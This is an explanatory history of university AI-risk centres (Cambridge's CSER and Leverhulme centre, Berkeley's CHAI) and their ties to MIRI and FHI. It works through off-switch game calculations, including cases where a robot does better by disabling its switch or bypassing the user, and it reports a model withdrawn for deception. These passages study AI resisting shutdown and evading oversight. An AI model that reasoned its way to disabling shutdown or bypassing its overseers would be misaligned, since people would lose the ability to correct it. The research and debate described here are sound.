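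In the same Templeton interview, Ó hÉigeartaigh started with nuclear war, climate change and the loss of species. He borrowed the biologist Paul Ehrlich's comparison of losing species to removing rivets from an aeroplane, where nothing happens until removing one more makes a wing fall off. He turned to AI later, calling it "something of an x factor". He said that existing systems were not capable enough to threaten humanity, but that this might be very different in 20 to 50 years. He also warned against thinking too much about Hollywood scenarios, which have to tell a good story and may not be realistic.

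The 2021 submission gives a good idea of what Cambridge was willing to endorse. The philosophers entered CSER as evidence of their influence outside academia, much as Oxford's had done with Bostrom. Of the six publications they cited, two are about the environment, one is about fairness between generations, one about creativity in science and one about classifying catastrophes. The sixth, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which CSER wrote with FHI and others, is the only one mainly about AI. It deals with the misuse of AI by criminals, propagandists and hostile states, not with a system that escapes human control. According to the submission, all six had passed peer review, though its reference for this one gives only a preprint server.

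The submission's claims of influence are similarly broad. CSER's researchers helped members of Parliament to set up a cross-party group on future generations, and the group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without them. The submission also claims influence through Dasgupta, whom it calls CSER's chair. In May 2014 he helped to organise a workshop at the Vatican and urged the Pope to speak about climate change, and the resulting report partly informed the encyclical *Laudato si'*. But the workshop took place almost a year before CSER's first listed appointment, and Dasgupta had been a Cambridge economist since 1992. In the submission, CSER therefore benefits from an eminent adviser's work as well as his name.

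CSER's range of subjects made it easier for Cambridge to accept, but that acceptance didn't necessarily extend to its concerns about AI. A colleague could value the centre's work on pandemics or climate and still think superintelligence was a fantasy.

### A second centre, for AI alone

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge £10 million for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reports in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the money was to last ten years. Price would lead the centre with Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of machine learning, while Bostrom would lead a branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan one at Imperial College London and Russell one at Berkeley.

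This was stronger evidence of standing than anything CSER had obtained for itself, because the trust supports research of every kind and had no known commitment to the cause. According to Trinity College, Cambridge, the trust chose the centre as one of four in an open competition for "bold, disruptive thinking". The centre also had the right expertise, since three of its five leaders were AI researchers. FHI's main donor, by contrast, was still worried in 2017 about that institute's limited skill in machine learning.

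However, the trust was not paying for research on extinction. The word "risk" isn't in the centre's name, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes planned work on the "opportunities and challenges" of AI in the short and long term. Price described its projects, which ranged from science to philosophy, as a "root structure" that would reach researchers in many fields. Researchers concerned about biased software or job losses could join without accepting Tallinn's view of the future. Bostrom and Russell could pursue their own view in the same network without the funder or their colleagues having to endorse it.

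### Both centres in 2026

Cambridge has since grouped the two centres under its Institute for Technology and Humanity. The historian Matthew Connelly became CSER's director in July 2023. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a $1 million grant and says the institute's support paid for a five-year directorship that CSER could not otherwise have filled. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and its president had written a testimonial for CSER's 2021 submission. More than ten years after its launch, CSER still depended on a donor that already shared its concerns to pay for its director.

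In January 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed 18 full-time staff, including administrators, with Jessica Bland as deputy director. Rees and Tallinn were still on its advisory board, but Price, Bostrom and Russell were not. The centre listed Ó hÉigeartaigh among its alumni, as head of a programme on AI. In 2026 the university's Centre for Science and Policy page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* also listed among the members an assistant professor in global risk and resilience who specialises in health security.

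The Leverhulme Centre has lost its Oxford branch but keeps those at Imperial and Berkeley, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. CSaP named the philosopher Stephen Cave as director in 2025. The university sought a temporary executive director for 2026, working three days a week, because the academic director was also helping to run the parent institute. The advertisement, the University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, lists fundraising among the duties and mentions a growing set of teaching programmes, which FHI never had. The centre opened in 2016, so under the original plan the trust's ten years of funding are ending.

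## What changed when an AI professor founded a centre at Berkeley?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. Russell had written the textbook from which many AI researchers learned the subject, whereas Bostrom and Price were philosophers, and researchers could reply that neither had built the technology. Russell's group restated part of the worry about uncontrollable machines as mathematics and published it at AI conferences. The mathematics covers much less than the full worry, and CHAI's own researchers have found some of the most serious gaps.

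### The author of the textbook

Russell studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined Berkeley, where he later chaired his department. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. CHAI's *Our People* calls the book "the standard text in AI" and says that over 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it. CHAI is describing its own founder's work, but Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, also calls it the standard textbook. In 2008, Yudkowsky had named it as a rare technical work that mentioned the intelligence explosion.

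Sceptical computer scientists had to argue with Russell as a colleague. They could not easily say that he misunderstood the technology, a criticism that FHI's main donor feared people might make of that institute. But knowing how to build AI systems is different from knowing how they will behave decades later, and other experts with similar records disagreed with him.

### One donor and eight professors

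Open Philanthropy gave the centre its first large grant, $5,555,550 over five years. Russell's co-investigators and collaborators were the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, and the computer scientists Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. All eight already held university posts, which they had won with other work and would keep if the centre failed, whereas most of FHI's staff were on short contracts. Abbeel was also working at OpenAI at the time, so the centre had a link to industry from the start.

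Russell already had some money for his own research. Open Philanthropy lists about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, as part of the network that Price led from Cambridge. He had committed most of it, or soon would, and did not plan to announce a centre without much more. He had also applied for $7 million to $10 million over ten years from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science. Competition for that money was strong and the decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy chose not to wait. It knew of no other funder likely to offer a substantial sum soon. Berkeley's centre opened when it did because one donor already shared Russell's concerns, much as James Martin had shared Bostrom's.

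The donor funded the centre largely to give AI safety more academic standing. It expected a centre to help researchers learn about the subject and perhaps build careers in it, and hoped that a well-funded one at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It had been studying how philanthropists build new fields and thought that successful attempts very often included funding academic centres. It also knew of no other mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was as focused on the dangers as Russell.

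Although the centre had a famous founder and five years of funding, Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast that gave only a 50% chance that, two years on, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good. The test was not hard, since one favourable adviser was enough and Russell expected to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year alone if he could raise the full budget.

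Journalists were kinder to Berkeley than they had been to Cambridge in 2012. Carmichael's *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse* placed Berkeley on "a growing list of reputable institutions" trying to stop AI from destroying humanity. In the *Los Angeles Times*, Khan's *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (2016) paired Berkeley's centre with a new one at the University of Southern California, run jointly by engineers and social workers. The article gave little sign that anyone at Berkeley was worried about extinction.

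### From a warning to a game

The research CHAI became known for began before its launch. In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a numerical reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Choosing the right reward is difficult. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Since the late 1990s, Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes a person's behaviour and infers what reward they are pursuing.

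*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning to give a robot its goals. The first is that the robot adopts people's desires as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn to want coffee itself, when it should want the people to get theirs. The second is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as if no robot were watching. Somebody teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to go slowly, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

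Their alternative, which Russell later called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and then receive the same reward. The size of the reward depends on θ, which represents what the human values. Only the human knows θ, but the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximises the expected total reward. Sharing the reward gives the robot a reason to learn what the human values and the human a reason to teach it, although nobody has programmed either of them to do so.

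Suppose, for example, that a woman values each paperclip at 0.52 and each staple at 0.48. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Considering only her own output, she should make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would then learn only that she prefers paperclips. If it had started out treating every paperclip value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If she instead makes one paperclip and one staple, she loses 0.04 on her own output but shows the robot that she values the two almost equally. It then makes 50 of each, and she gains 3.2.

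The paper opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the long-term importance of the problem, then immediately mentions self-driving cars and personal assistants. A referee who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still accept the definitions and check the proofs. The paper appeared in 2016 at NeurIPS, one of the big machine-learning conferences that had published none of the main arguments for AI catastrophe between 2008 and 2014.

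### The off switch

Omohundro had argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to stop people from unplugging it. Russell's version was "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In a second paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The robot in this game can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which leaves the human free to switch it off. It is trying to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action is.

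Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows whether the action is good or bad will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The extra 4 comes from preventing a loss of 10 that would otherwise occur four times in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human chooses rationally, a robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

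People make mistakes, however. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of action the robot proposes. Every mistake costs 10, because the human either blocks a benefit of 10 or allows a loss of 10:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting beats acting at once only when *e* is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

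The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than it is. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will tolerate a human error rate of only 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They assumed, more realistically than a fixed *e*, that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but the outcome still depends on the balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability.

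The result also depends on the robot treating a human's decision to switch it off as evidence that its action was bad. Bostrom's machine for calculating pi was certain of its goal, so it had nothing to learn from somebody who wanted to stop it. In 2015, researchers from MIRI and FHI had tried to write a goal that would let people shut a machine down, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to keep its switch working because it is uncertain about its goal.

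Designers shouldn't make a robot as uncertain as possible, though, because a very unsure robot doesn't know which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that as uncertainty rises, a robot loses usefulness faster if it has more actions to choose from. They concluded that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

### When the robot stops deferring

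CHAI's researchers soon questioned whether people should want robots to obey them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they really want can always serve them better than one that follows their orders literally. The proof assumes that the robot has a sound idea of what people value, and the paper examines how the robot's performance suffers when that assumption fails.

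In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, written with funding from MIRI, Carey (2017) showed that this could fail badly. In his example, a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in one robot out of ten. Half of those faulty robots face a situation in which they calculate that an action that does 50 units of damage would bring a gain of 54. They are uncertain about what the human values, as the theory recommends, but the error makes the action score well under every possibility they consider, so they ignore any order to stop. This happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5 units. The game never yields a gain of more than 2, so on average people lose by playing it. A robot with a hard-wired instruction to obey the switch would gain them 0.9 instead, unless it found a way to avoid situations in which anybody could press the switch.

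Carey argued that people want an off switch in case the designers have made a mistake, while the theorem assumes they haven't. He called the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This is the strongest objection to the approach, because an ordinary bug is enough for it to apply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. Milli and colleagues suggested that a robot could obey for a while and check how well its model predicted the person's orders before relying on that model. Carey replied that a check for one kind of error leaves the others in place. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, reported his result and proposed experiments with mechanisms other than uncertainty about rewards.

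The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), a CHAI team that included Russell, dropped that assumption. They imagined an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

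| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, and the average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant does better by running old code without asking, since the worst outcome there is mild, and asking only about new code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Even though both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing, the best plan has the assistant bypass the user half the time. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often. An advanced AI would probably know a great deal that its users don't, so this matters most for the machines that worried Russell.

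The philosopher Sven Neth raised two further doubts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). First, the robot waits because it expects to learn something, but the theorem that learning always helps applies only to an agent certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. No real computer can do those calculations in every case, so a sensible machine would have some doubt that it will always follow the rules. Second, the robot might mishear the answer. For example, a robot might think its owner will value a hotel booking at anything from −10 to 90, with every figure equally likely. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so a chance of mishearing only slightly above 1% would cancel the advantage of asking.

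Neth also observes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. The theorem describes an ideal agent, and engineers would have to show that a trained model resembles it. Some researchers have tried other designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all the standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment. It proposes ranking several separate rewards, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards.

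The objections make the off-switch theorem look fragile, but they also show that Russell's group had stated its argument precisely enough for critics to test it mathematically. Carey and Garber could name an assumption, remove it and calculate the result. Critics who found the superintelligent paperclip maker in Bostrom's 2003 paper implausible had no similar calculation to make. None of these calculations gives the probability that AI will kill everyone.

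### *Human Compatible* and the fourth edition

Russell put the case to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He blamed what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it works out how to achieve it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out the three principles of his alternative. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

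In the book, Russell called the off switch "the core of the problem of control". His example was a digital assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, whose value to the assistant's owner could be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. Russell also gave a present-day example of a badly chosen objective, social media systems built to maximise engagement, which they can do by changing what their users want. This starting point was more familiar than Bostrom's and involved no superintelligence.

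The textbook's fourth edition followed in 2020. In the preface, Russell and Norvig explain that they have dropped the earlier editions' assumption that the designer would supply the machine's objective. The opening chapter introduces the value alignment problem and discusses the risk of losing control to superintelligent systems, and a later chapter works through the off-switch game. Students therefore meet the problem as part of the ordinary subject, which no centre or journal article could have arranged. But Russell and Norvig chose the contents themselves, and lecturers can skip chapters, so the new edition is stronger evidence that the two of them thought the problem belonged in the syllabus than that their colleagues did.

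### At the machine-learning conferences

CHAI's members kept publishing at the same conferences as other AI researchers. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) counts 32 papers by the centre's students between May 2022 and April 2023, and lists members' work at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. One ICML paper described how to beat Go programs that play better than any human, using a strategy that wouldn't fool a person. Others dealt with social media recommendations or with robots learning from demonstrations. The Go result supports Russell's view that engineers don't really understand the systems they train, but readers could follow most of this research without knowing about existential risk.

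The centre's main idea took longer to work on anything realistic. Most early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, because the robot has to plan for every goal the human might have. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, greatly reduced the computation required and no longer had to assume that the human was perfectly rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) made a larger advance in *AssistanceZero*. They trained an assistant that helped people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they wanted.

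A simulated player working alone completed about 71% of a house in 200 building moves. With the new assistant, the pair completed about 80% and the player made 158 moves. A standard learning method produced an assistant that hardly built anything, because its early guesses were usually wrong and it learned to do nothing. Real people also needed fewer moves with the new assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

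That is good evidence that the method can handle a complicated task, but the experiment did not test off switches. Laidlaw and colleagues concede that assistance games "remain a poorly studied method" for training assistants. AI companies mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback instead, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this encourages a model to fool the raters and gives it no reason to ask what the user meant. By 2025, the field's referees had judged CHAI's approach worth publishing, but the companies had not adopted it for their products.

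### Where the graduates went

CHAI also trained doctoral students in computer science, who could then teach the subject elsewhere. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of both founding papers, became an assistant professor at MIT, and Karthika Mohan was appointed at Oregon State (CHAI, 2021). Jaime Fernández Fisac went to Princeton, Dorsa Sadigh to Stanford, Andrea Bajcsy to Carnegie Mellon and Erdem Bıyık to the University of Southern California. The departments that hired them had no stake in CHAI's success, and probably judged them more on their research on robots and learning than on any view about extinction. Sadigh and Hadfield-Menell had also started their doctorates before the centre existed.

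Other former members joined the companies whose systems they had been studying how to control. Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Alex Turner went to Google DeepMind, and Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer went to OpenAI. Others went into nonprofits. Adam Gleave founded FAR AI, Dan Hendrycks became director of the Center for AI Safety, and Lawrence Chan joined METR, which tests what AI models can do. Some took ordinary industry jobs, for example at the self-driving car company Cruise.

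### CHAI in 2026

The centre is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, among people who use the same methods and publish at the same conferences. FHI never had that advantage in its philosophy faculty. CHAI has drawn its money from a narrower group of funders, which makes it more like the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge than an ordinary computer science laboratory. Russell reported in 2023 that it relied on gifts from donors who share its objective, and it held its first government-funded workshop, with NSF money, only in October 2022.

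Russell still leads CHAI's research, and its faculty list still includes Abbeel, Dragan, Selman, Wellman, Singh Baveja and Griffiths, who is now at Princeton. Newer members include Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who apply AI to health. CHAI invited about 250 people to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* on the Californian coast in June 2026. The call for posters listed 15 topics, including guardrails for language models and AI governance, but not extinction. Assistance games and human–AI collaboration were listed together as one topic.

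Russell has become more outspoken. In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he said he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People took it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what humans want and then leaving it to run, which he considers unattainable. He wants governments to certify AI models before companies can sell them, as they do with passenger aircraft.

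## How closely were the university centres tied to MIRI and LessWrong?

The centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley shared ideas, donors and some people with MIRI and the circle around LessWrong. Oxford had the closest ties and Berkeley the loosest. Someone who hears the same warning from a professor, a charity and a foundation may therefore mistake it for three independent opinions, when all three learned it from one another. MIRI stayed outside the universities, and some of the bluntest criticism of its research came from people inside this network.

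### A blog that began at Oxford

LessWrong grew out of a university institute's blog, so ideas did not move only from internet forums into universities. FHI started the blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006 as part of its outreach, according to Sandberg, who calls it a seed for LessWrong. At first several people wrote for it, on reasoning and the future. Yudkowsky had no academic post, but his essays appeared there alongside those of professors. He moved them to LessWrong in 2009, and Hanson, a research associate at FHI, kept Overcoming Bias as his personal blog.

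LessWrong grew out of a blog whose two main authors were Yudkowsky, its founder, and Hanson, an FHI associate. In late 2008 the two argued publicly on the blog for weeks about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, and this was one of his central claims. Hanson expected many systems to improve together and trade with one another, as firms do in a growing economy.

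Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, described the exchange of ideas from MIRI's side in its *2018 Update*. He recalled that conversations about AI risk in 1998 went in circles because even the people who took it seriously were confused. By 2018, he wrote, a 14-year-old could skip those conversations by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He said MIRI had helped people understand that AI accidents matter. If he was right, Bostrom's book partly reports a discussion in which MIRI took part, so it is not an independent check on MIRI's views.

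### Joint papers

After speaking at FHI's 2008 conference, Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-wrote a chapter with Bostrom, an Oxford professor, for a Cambridge University Press handbook published in 2014. The chapter, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", opens with a bank whose mortgage algorithm approves fewer and fewer black applicants, although it has no information about their race, and only later discusses superintelligence.

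In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI published "Corrigibility" with Stuart Armstrong of FHI, at a workshop attached to a large AI conference. "Corrigibility" described an only partly successful attempt to write a goal that would let people shut a machine down, and examined a method Armstrong had proposed at Oxford.

Armstrong then worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on the related problem of how to let people interrupt a learning system repeatedly without the system learning anything from the interruptions. More than a hundred media articles mentioned their paper, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, and two of DeepMind's founders pinned tweets about it. A problem from a workshop paper had reached one of the leading AI companies through an Oxford researcher within about a year and a half.

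The same review describes a paper by Jan Leike, an FHI research associate, with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, on how players in a game can learn to predict one another. A player can do this only if it initially assigns some probability to the other's actual strategy, which is hard to arrange when each strategy depends on predicting the other. The paper offered a solution and appeared at a conference on uncertainty in AI, whose referees had no reason to favour either institute. MIRI could therefore satisfy academic reviewers when it wrote up a self-contained piece of mathematics, with or without an Oxford co-author.

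### The donors they had in common

Jaan Tallinn links all four organisations. He became interested in the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, gave money to MIRI, paid for CSER's first activities and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He was also the main early donor to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps university groups hire people and buy things faster than their universities can. Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and then joined CHAI, founded BERI in 2017.

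The main grants overlap in much the same way:

| Year | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 2013 | Jaan Tallinn | CSER | seed donation |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | FHI researchers | $1.8 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Russell, before CHAI opened | about $340,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | MIRI | one project |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $5.56 million over five years |
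| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| from 2017 | BERI | FHI, CSER and CHAI | mainly staff and services |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | up to £13.3 million |
| about 2023 | Future of Life Institute | CSER | $1 million |

Even the separate rows partly overlap. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round before making its own grants. Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first technical researchers on AI safety, helped to run that round and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI.

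The Future of Life Institute also gave potential applicants a survey of research topics. Its acknowledgements listed contributions from Dewey, Russell, Soares and MIRI, and from a workshop in Oxford that had studied MIRI's research agenda. Some of the people who had suggested what to fund then won grants. The round was still competitive. According to *Future of Life Institute grant*, a page by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, 37 of nearly 300 applications succeeded, including projects in law and economics.

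People inside the network noticed how few donors it had. In the *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, a guide for donors, the reviewer admired the field's most important funder but thought its vitality should not "depend on a single person". Staff also donated to one another's organisations. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, publicly explained why he was donating to MIRI. The *2017 AI Risk Literature Review* pointed out that other donors could infer little from this about whether MIRI was a better choice than FHI, because giving to his own employer would have been improper.

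Shared donors can weaken the evidence even if they don't dictate anyone's conclusions. A foundation that already worries about AI will tend to pick researchers who worry about it too, so their later agreement with the foundation is unsurprising.

### Outside experts read MIRI's papers

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on Agent Foundations, an agenda concerning the mathematics of an ideal reasoner rather than the systems that companies were building. Open Philanthropy found this work so hard to judge that in 2016 it organised its own review. MIRI chose five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. One had appeared in the proceedings of a conference on computer-checked proofs, two were finished papers, one was a draft, and one was too new to have been written up.

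Four of the five papers were about logical uncertainty. A reasoner with limited time cannot check every mathematical statement, so it has to guess at some of them. For example, the trillionth digit of pi is fixed, but a person who has not calculated it would sensibly give each possible digit a one in ten chance. MIRI wanted a general theory of how to assign such probabilities. The remaining paper was about how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself, as an AI would have to if it designed its successor.

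Four technical advisers reviewed the written work, among them Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. They generally thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Judging by their discussion, the advisers thought all of it together was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving the problems it addressed would be crucial to making AI safe, and thought it especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's models, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

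The paper on self-reference, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the clear exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. It is also the only one of the five papers that Open Philanthropy lists as appearing in conference proceedings.

The review was an imperfect test. Open Philanthropy had asked for results from MIRI's newer staff, partly to avoid judging papers that Christiano had helped to write. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If so, poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research, but MIRI also could not expect outsiders to vouch for it. Soares (2016) answered the reviewers publicly in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, and MIRI (2016) called their criticisms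 generally reasonable.

Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Both had worked at FHI, and the foundation considered MIRI well aligned with its own values. But it decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It justified even that sum partly by MIRI's past contributions, especially its early and detailed account of the alignment problem. Shared values and old ties helped MIRI get the grant, but the foundation's report on it was not favourable.

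Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI was undiplomatic. It believed MIRI had often made AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. A university centre that wanted to recruit those researchers therefore had a practical reason to keep some distance from MIRI.

### MIRI stops sharing

In November 2018 MIRI moved further from academia by announcing that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless someone made a case for releasing them.

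One reason was safety, which Soares explained in MIRI's announcement by comparing two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks an upper and a lower limit for each number in a calculation. This makes the answers more trustworthy but does not make the computer faster, so publishing the method would not speed up AI. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell beforehand which its insights would resemble. Its researchers had been avoiding lines of thought for fear of where they might lead, and reported that they thought more freely in private.

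Soares was also uncomfortable with academic papers. He knew of no AI journal or conference that would welcome a result for making its authors a little less confused. Readers of MIRI's papers kept misunderstanding why it had written them, and he apologised for explaining this badly.

He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism from outside. A university centre could hardly have accepted those drawbacks. Doctoral students need publications to find posts, because hiring panels cannot judge secret work. CHAI's students were publishing at machine-learning conferences while MIRI was withdrawing from them, so by the end of 2018 outsiders could check CHAI's research for mistakes, but not most of MIRI's.

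### The charge of a closed network

Shazeda Ahmed came across the AI safety community as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into it, Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how it worked. They published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what it knows.

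Ahmed and colleagues started from the grants of Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and traced the history of the community's main ideas. They then examined four of its activities, which Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, lists as forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that these activities reinforce one another. In their example, a student reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, chooses a career after reading the forums, joins a company that builds language models, and continues to follow research on the same forums. Others go into universities and policy organisations, and all these people bring the community's ideas into the wider debate about AI.

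In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that people in the community post research on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it because they all feel the matter is urgent. The community also has its own donors, think tanks and polling organisations. For example, Open Philanthropy's records list a $100,000 grant to AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, paid through MIRI.

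Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some professors had used Future Fund money to free themselves from teaching without asking what the donor wanted to achieve. Ahmed and colleagues had also seen people on the forums advise one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Ahmed contrasted this with industries such as tobacco, where researchers are expected to disclose who pays them.

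These findings support a more specific criticism of the university centres, that they made a closed network look like several independent sources. A journalist could quote an Oxford philosopher, a survey and a charity without knowing that all three had the same donor and that the people behind them had read one another's drafts. The study makes this plausible, but it did not test whether any centre's conclusions were wrong or came from MIRI. It also describes the community around 2022, when FHI was 17 years old and CHAI was six.

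Treating all these people as one community also hides some of their disagreements. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 to give their own views instead of deferring to others. They were more divided than outsiders might suppose, and many criticised MIRI.

Ahmed's side of the debate also has its own network. The special issue's editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found papers like these too negative or too sweeping, so they collected them in one issue. Contributors helped review one another's papers. The work may be sound, as may Bostrom's 2002 paper in his own association's journal, but outside reviewers would have made both more credible.

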